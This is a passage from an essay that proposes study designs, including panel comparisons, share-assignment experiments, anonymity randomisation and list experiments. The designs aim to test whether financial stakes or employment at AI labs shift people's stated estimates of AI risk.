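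A survey taken only afterwards would find both groups at 11%, which would suggest that employers make no difference. Comparing the two groups' changes suggests that joining a lab lowered estimates by 3 points, because the change among people who stayed is probably what would have happened without the move. This assumes that the people who joined weren't already becoming less worried, so researchers should check by collecting several estimates before anyone moves. A hiring freeze would be a better test if it stopped some people from starting jobs they had already accepted.

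LEAP already surveys the same people repeatedly and records where they work when they enroll. But only about 27 of its 339 experts (8%) work at leading labs, and few members are likely to join or leave one in any given year. Doctoral students close to graduation would be a better group to follow, because most will soon choose an employer. Murphy and colleagues also mention two earlier surveys that matched some respondents with answers they had given years before. Similar matching could identify people who had since joined or left a company.

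People who change jobs may gain inside information as well as shares, so if their risk estimates also change, researchers can't tell which was the cause. To separate the two, researchers would need to study people whose shares change while their work stays the same. For example, a company that decided to pay its safety evaluators in cash instead of shares could switch a randomly chosen half first and compare the two groups' risk ratings for the same models.

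In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) gave randomly chosen Israeli voters stocks to trade for up to seven weeks before the 2015 election, while a control group received none. The people with stocks became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process, apparently because trading made them more aware of the economic cost of conflict. Since people also learned from owning shares, even random assignment doesn't neatly separate the effect of financial interest from the effect of knowledge.

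Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI risk by giving one group of volunteers shares in an AI company and another group shares of equal value in a supermarket chain, and asking both for their risk estimates before and after. If estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 3-point effect would take about 700 people in each group, or fewer if people's answers were fairly stable over time. The volunteers would have far less money at stake than a lab employee, so finding no effect wouldn't rule out bias among employees. But if a few hundred dollars in shares clearly changed volunteers' estimates, that would be a good reason to worry that a few million dollars affects what employees say.

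Other studies could test whether researchers say what they believe, though not whether motivated reasoning has shaped those beliefs. A survey team could tell a random half of a lab's staff that their answers would be anonymous and the other half that their names would be published. Lower risk estimates from the anonymous half would suggest that employees exaggerate the danger in public, while higher estimates would suggest that they hold back.

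Employees may not trust a promise of anonymity, but a method called a list experiment doesn't depend on one. Half the staff see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think my employer is moving too fast to be safe". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of staff agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody can tell which ones. The method needs a lot of people, because even with 500 on each list, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points.
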